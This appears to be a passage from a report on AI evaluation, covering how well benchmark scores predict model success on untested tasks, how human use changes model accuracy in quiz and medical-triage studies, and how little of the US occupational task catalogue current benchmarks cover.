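The team applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The ratings also showed problems with construct validity. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

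For each model, Zhou and colleagues then trained an assessor, a program that estimates the model's probability of success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text instead. One represented the words as lists of numbers (embeddings), and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

The main figures in the table are AUROC values. If one question is drawn at random from those the model got right and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate models.

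| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of the assessor's training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

Someone who knew only a model's average score would have to give every question the same probability of a correct answer, which yields an AUROC of 0.5. The demand ratings predicted success much better, even on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings were useless. This is good evidence that a few general properties of a task help predict whether a model will succeed at it.

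But the predictions were less accurate when whole benchmarks were missing from the assessor's training, which is the case where users need them most. The assessor's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in what the 20 benchmarks covered. If they are right, a broader set of questions would improve the predictions.

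Across all the questions, o1 was right 84% of the time. Suppose a user gave it only the half that an assessor with an AUROC of 0.71 rated most likely to succeed. By a rough calculation, o1 would be right on about 92% of those questions, if the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Its failure rate would fall from 16% to about 8%, which is still far too high for work that has to be right 99% of the time.

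All of these questions were text with answers that a program or a language model could grade, and o1 is now an old model. The experiment shows that the method can predict results on one set of exam-like questions from results on others, but it did not test predictions about agents that work with files and tools for hours.

### When people use the model

In most benchmarks, the model gets the whole question at once, but people using a model tend to leave things out, rephrase the question or misread the answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgement. It compared the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on their own, people on their own, and people who could chat with one of the models. The main study recruited 650 online workers and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer.

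GPT-4o and Llama differed in accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points when tested on their own. The difference shrank to 9 points when people used the models, or to 5 if people first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found that users made questions more ambiguous in the conversations, which lowered accuracy, but also caught some of the models' mistakes, of which Llama made more. On maths, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

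The model's accuracy on a particular question was also a poor guide to how well people would answer it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas it would have been about 0.9 if working with a person had made no difference. The gap between the models' scores and those of people using them also depended on how the models were allowed to answer. It averaged 21 points when they had to give a single letter and 10 points when they could answer freely.

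Medical advice is a more serious example. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a randomised trial of 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again.

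Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share hardly changed (54.8% to 54.2%). Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) on its own, so people with its advice still did somewhat worse than the app. In separate interviews, some people doubted ChatGPT's sources, found its answers too generic or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

Kopka and colleagues ran the trial in March 2024 and showed people a finished answer instead of letting them chat with the model. The result therefore doesn't reflect mistakes people make when describing their symptoms, or any benefit from follow-up questions. A current model might also give better advice.

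Other trials have had very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on case descriptions, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. But the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 clinicians. The benefit of a model depends on what its users already know and what they do with its answers, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

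Users may also not know what to ask. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client called Anna wants to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on either date. It did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or took longer than expected. The answer would have passed a benchmark that covered only the two dates.

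### How much work the benchmarks cover

If scores carry over poorly to untested tasks, the number of tasks researchers have tested matters. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model matched each benchmark question to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and a task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks (about 5%), in 208 occupations, were covered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

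Mercor profits from demand for new tests. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand its evaluation business. That doesn't make the map wrong, and Mercor publishes its selection rules and calls the results provisional, but the rules make coverage look low. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models had largely solved, tests made up only of questions, and most tests with private tasks. It also limited the number of benchmarks for each group of jobs. O*NET also includes roofers and other manual workers, most of whose tasks a language model couldn't attempt.

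In another way, the map overstates how much is known. A model that answers all five questions on a task correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 flawless cases. A "covered" task is therefore only one that somebody has started to test, and a model's reliability on it is still unknown.

The result also depends on how finely researchers divide up work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises a study that used broader categories. Together, the benchmarks in that study covered 56.5% of work activities and 85.4% of 41 skill categories. GDPval alone covered 47.8% of the activities and 58.5% of the skill categories. Preferring these higher figures means assuming that a test of one task in a category is informative about the rest, and that assumption needs testing.

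Benchmarks also cover occupations unevenly. *AI Agents for Human Work* reports that agent benchmarks focus on programming, although 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. Mercor found that benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in its main healthcare group. Benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill. For example, lawyers' tasks have a lot of coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none. This is what one would expect if test makers focus on the work where the most money is.

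Cost is another obstacle. Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. On average, a project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost about $630. The projects come from 23 fields, or roughly ten per field. To show that an AI agent's failure rate is at most 1% in just one field, a tester would need the agent to complete 300 projects without a failure. At the same price, these projects would cost about $190,000, not including the cost of judging the agent's work.

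New benchmarks can also quickly stop distinguishing the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which the best models' scores had become hard to tell apart on 29. This had happened to 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also to 42.9% of those less than two years old. On APEX-Agents, the best score rose from 24.0% in early 2026 to 75.5% on a revised version. A test like this may soon stop distinguishing the best models, although its tasks may still be useful for checking that a new model hasn't got worse.

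Tests of realistic work are less rare than they were in 2024, when Bean's team stopped collecting papers. Several work benchmarks from 2026 use long projects, messy files and demanding pass marks. *DAYJOB* has 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files, and the agent has to find some information that the client didn't know to ask about.

These tests provide direct evidence about more kinds of work, but they don't test whether success at one kind predicts success at another. To test that, researchers would have to use a model's results on lawyers' tasks to forecast its performance in an untested occupation, such as court clerk, and record the forecast before testing the model on the clerk's work.
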